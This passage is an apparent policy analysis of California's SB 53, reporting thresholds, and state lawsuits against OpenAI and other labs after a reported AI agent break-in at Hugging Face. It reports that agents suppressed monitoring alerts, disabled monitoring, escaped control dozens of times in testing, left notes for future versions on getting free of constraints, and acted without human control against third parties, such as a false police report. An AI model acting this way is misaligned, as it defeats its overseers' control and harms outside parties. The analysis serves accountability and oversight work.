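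A later discovery may fit the fourth description better. According to the lawsuit, as summarised in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If an agent did this deceptively during ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations would not exempt OpenAI from reporting it, but the state would still have to show that the behaviour materially increased catastrophic risk.

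The definition also leaves a gap for financial damage. Suppose a model evaded its developer's control and destroyed $900 million worth of data without injuring anybody. The second description would not apply because the loss was below $1 billion, nor would the third, because nobody was hurt. The developer would not have to report the incident unless the model had also deceived the developer.

### Threshold, list or search?

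The reporting gap arose because SB 53 made most of the reporting duty depend on how much harm had already happened, not because of its list of routes to harm. The list includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade control, so the legislature had anticipated this type of event fairly well.

A high severity threshold is easier to defend for planning than for reporting. A company can plan for a disaster that would kill 50 people before one happens. But if it reports losses of control only after someone is hurt, the state learns little from harmless incidents that might have been warnings. The complaint alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report few, if any, of these incidents unless they had injured people.

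One reason to have some threshold is that models ignore instructions in tests fairly often, and an office that received a report each time could easily overlook the serious cases. But a model attacking a stranger's computers is much more unusual, and a threshold could distinguish between the two without requiring an injury.

Better reporting might have helped prevent a later attack, but not this one. The attack happened partly because OpenAI had not looked hard enough for weaknesses in its testing. It had recognised cyberattacks and loss of control as risks for years, yet it ran a dangerous test in an environment that was less isolated than it believed. Identifying hazards includes trying to break such controls, because a developer can only assume that an untested control works.

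Warning signs reportedly preceded the attack. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts from other states wrote to OpenAI, citing press reports that an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could get free of the company's constraints. In some earlier tests, monitoring systems had been disconnected. The California complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI has acknowledged that it learned from Hugging Face about the attack, which at least supports the claim that its monitoring was inadequate.

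SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from using its own models, so the law covered internal testing at least partly. But the company decides how thoroughly to search for ways a test could go wrong. A statute could require the company to examine the test environment as carefully as the model before switching off any safeguards.

### The missing risk tiers

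The Midas Project's September allegation concerned OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which the company published in May to comply with SB 53. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the framework commits OpenAI to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk and assigning it a tier from one to three for each. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. On that basis, it accused the company of violating SB 53 at least three times in 2026.

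OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and placed Astra in the highest cybersecurity category, "critical." It said the newer document explained how its practices met particular legal requirements.

This reply is stronger for some risks than for others. A published assessment of Astra's hacking ability gives readers much of the information a cyber tier would have provided, even if it is mislabeled. But the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment for loss of control, so for that risk OpenAI may have left out the information as well as the label.

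Anyone can check whether a document contains a tier, whereas the February dispute depended on an ambiguous sentence and a judgement about autonomy. If the company promises in its framework to publish a tier for each new model, a missing tier is good evidence of a violation. If it promises only to assign one internally, the Midas Project would need to know what happened inside the company. Either way, specific commitments make a company easier to hold to account, which may discourage companies from making them when the law does not require it.

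Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini that companies choose their own rules under SB 53 and then have to follow them. That freedom makes a breach harder to excuse, but it also lets a company respond to the September complaint by removing the tiers from the next version of its rules and publishing its reasons.

### What the states did

The 15 attorneys general who signed the August letter wrote that OpenAI might have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. They were from Iowa, Texas, Florida, Pennsylvania and 11 other states. None was from California, New York or Illinois, the three states with frontier AI laws covered in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

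They told OpenAI to preserve documents on 11 subjects, including earlier intrusions and any staff concerns about safeguards. They also demanded that it protect whistleblowers and stop testing its models' ability to carry out advanced attacks until it could show that it can test safely. The last demand is understandable, but a long halt would also be risky because these tests are one of the main ways a developer learns that a model has become dangerous. A company that expects legal trouble for testing may also become more reluctant to test.

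California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation about two months before he sued. At the end of September, his office served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI responded to the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to detail all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

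### A lawsuit under older laws

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. His announcement, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accused OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how well it contained and monitored its models and did not follow its own internal policies.

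The title page of the complaint cites two general laws, neither written for AI, and does not cite SB 53. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is a section of the Civil Code that lets public officials act against a public nuisance, meaning something that harms or obstructs a whole community. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a breach of another statute can count as an unlawful practice, so SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly.

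The remedy is one likely reason for this choice. SB 53 provides for penalties, whereas Boone reports that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones. Under the general laws, the state also does not have to show that the break-in meets SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident.

Bonta described the principle behind the suit as "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards" (Barmann 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). The principle resembles Britain's general duty towards people whom a business puts at risk. It covers a cyberattack that causes no injuries, and it would cover many hazards that nobody has listed.

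The case therefore supports having a general duty beside a list, because the state could act on an event that fell outside the list's reporting rule. But much is lost when the duty comes from laws as old and broad as these. They do not tell a developer how to search for hazards, and the state did not use them until four months after the attack. A court must first decide whether dangerous testing counts as a public nuisance, which could take years. The state also has to prove its case, although it says OpenAI is withholding much of the evidence. Britain's 1974 Act would instead put much of the burden of proof on OpenAI.

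The suit's claim that OpenAI misled people is possible only because the company had described its safeguards in public, so a more secretive company would have been harder to sue on that ground. The nuisance claim does not depend on such statements because it concerns the danger itself.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. His point about other labs could help OpenAI if a court judges it by industry practice, but it could also hurt the company because a problem that every lab has identified is hard to call unforeseeable.

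The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other advocacy groups had already prepared a wider case. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. It alleges many incidents in which the companies' models acted without human control, such as gaining access to an Australian government healthcare database and sending a false report to the Philadelphia police. SB 53 probably would not have required the companies to report either incident, because neither is said to have hurt anyone. Private groups cannot sue for penalties under SB 53, but they can try to sue under the Unfair Competition Law if they can show that they lost money or property.

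### Proposals to strengthen SB 53

OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 on 21 August. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It defined these incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

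The word "could" would be an improvement, because a company would not have to wait for deaths or huge losses before treating an event as serious. But the proposed definition is modelled closely on the Hugging Face break-in. It would exclude the false police report, which involved no confidential information, and a model that damaged a company's machines without reading its files. The Robens Committee criticised this habit of waiting for an accident and then correcting the fault that caused it. The monitoring might reveal more than the definition covers if somebody examined the records and the company had a duty to act on unexpected findings.

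Some observers suspected OpenAI's motives. The company had opposed SB 1047, and did not support SB 53 until after Governor Newsom signed it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quoted Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control systems company. Kimura warned that the new requirements could create a "moat" around established developers, because smaller ones would have to spend heavily on staff and monitoring. OpenAI had made a similar argument to Newsom a year earlier, saying that early-stage teams often could not absorb the costs of regulation.

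The suspicion is reasonable, but how far it applies depends on which companies the amendment would cover. A monitoring duty with SB 53's existing revenue threshold would spare most start-ups but still burden large rivals that had not yet built monitoring systems. Kimura accepted that the proposal could both help OpenAI and be necessary for safety. Calvin, who had criticised OpenAI in February, welcomed its acknowledgement that a model can be dangerous before release.

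State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, seems to have become more critical of the compromise. In July he told KQED that SB 53 was still a strong law but that the work was not finished. By September, according to Pho, he was saying it had been a mistake to choose the narrower law over SB 1047. He has a good argument on incident reporting. SB 1047 would have required developers to report, within 72 hours, incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, including a model acting without a user's request. The break-in would probably have met that test even though nobody was hurt.

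OpenAI made its proposals in the last days of California's legislative session, when it was unclear whether the legislature had time to adopt them. Neither Boone nor Barmann mentions any amendment to SB 53 in their November reports on the lawsuit. The annual review that SB 53 requires does not have to cover the definition of a critical safety incident.
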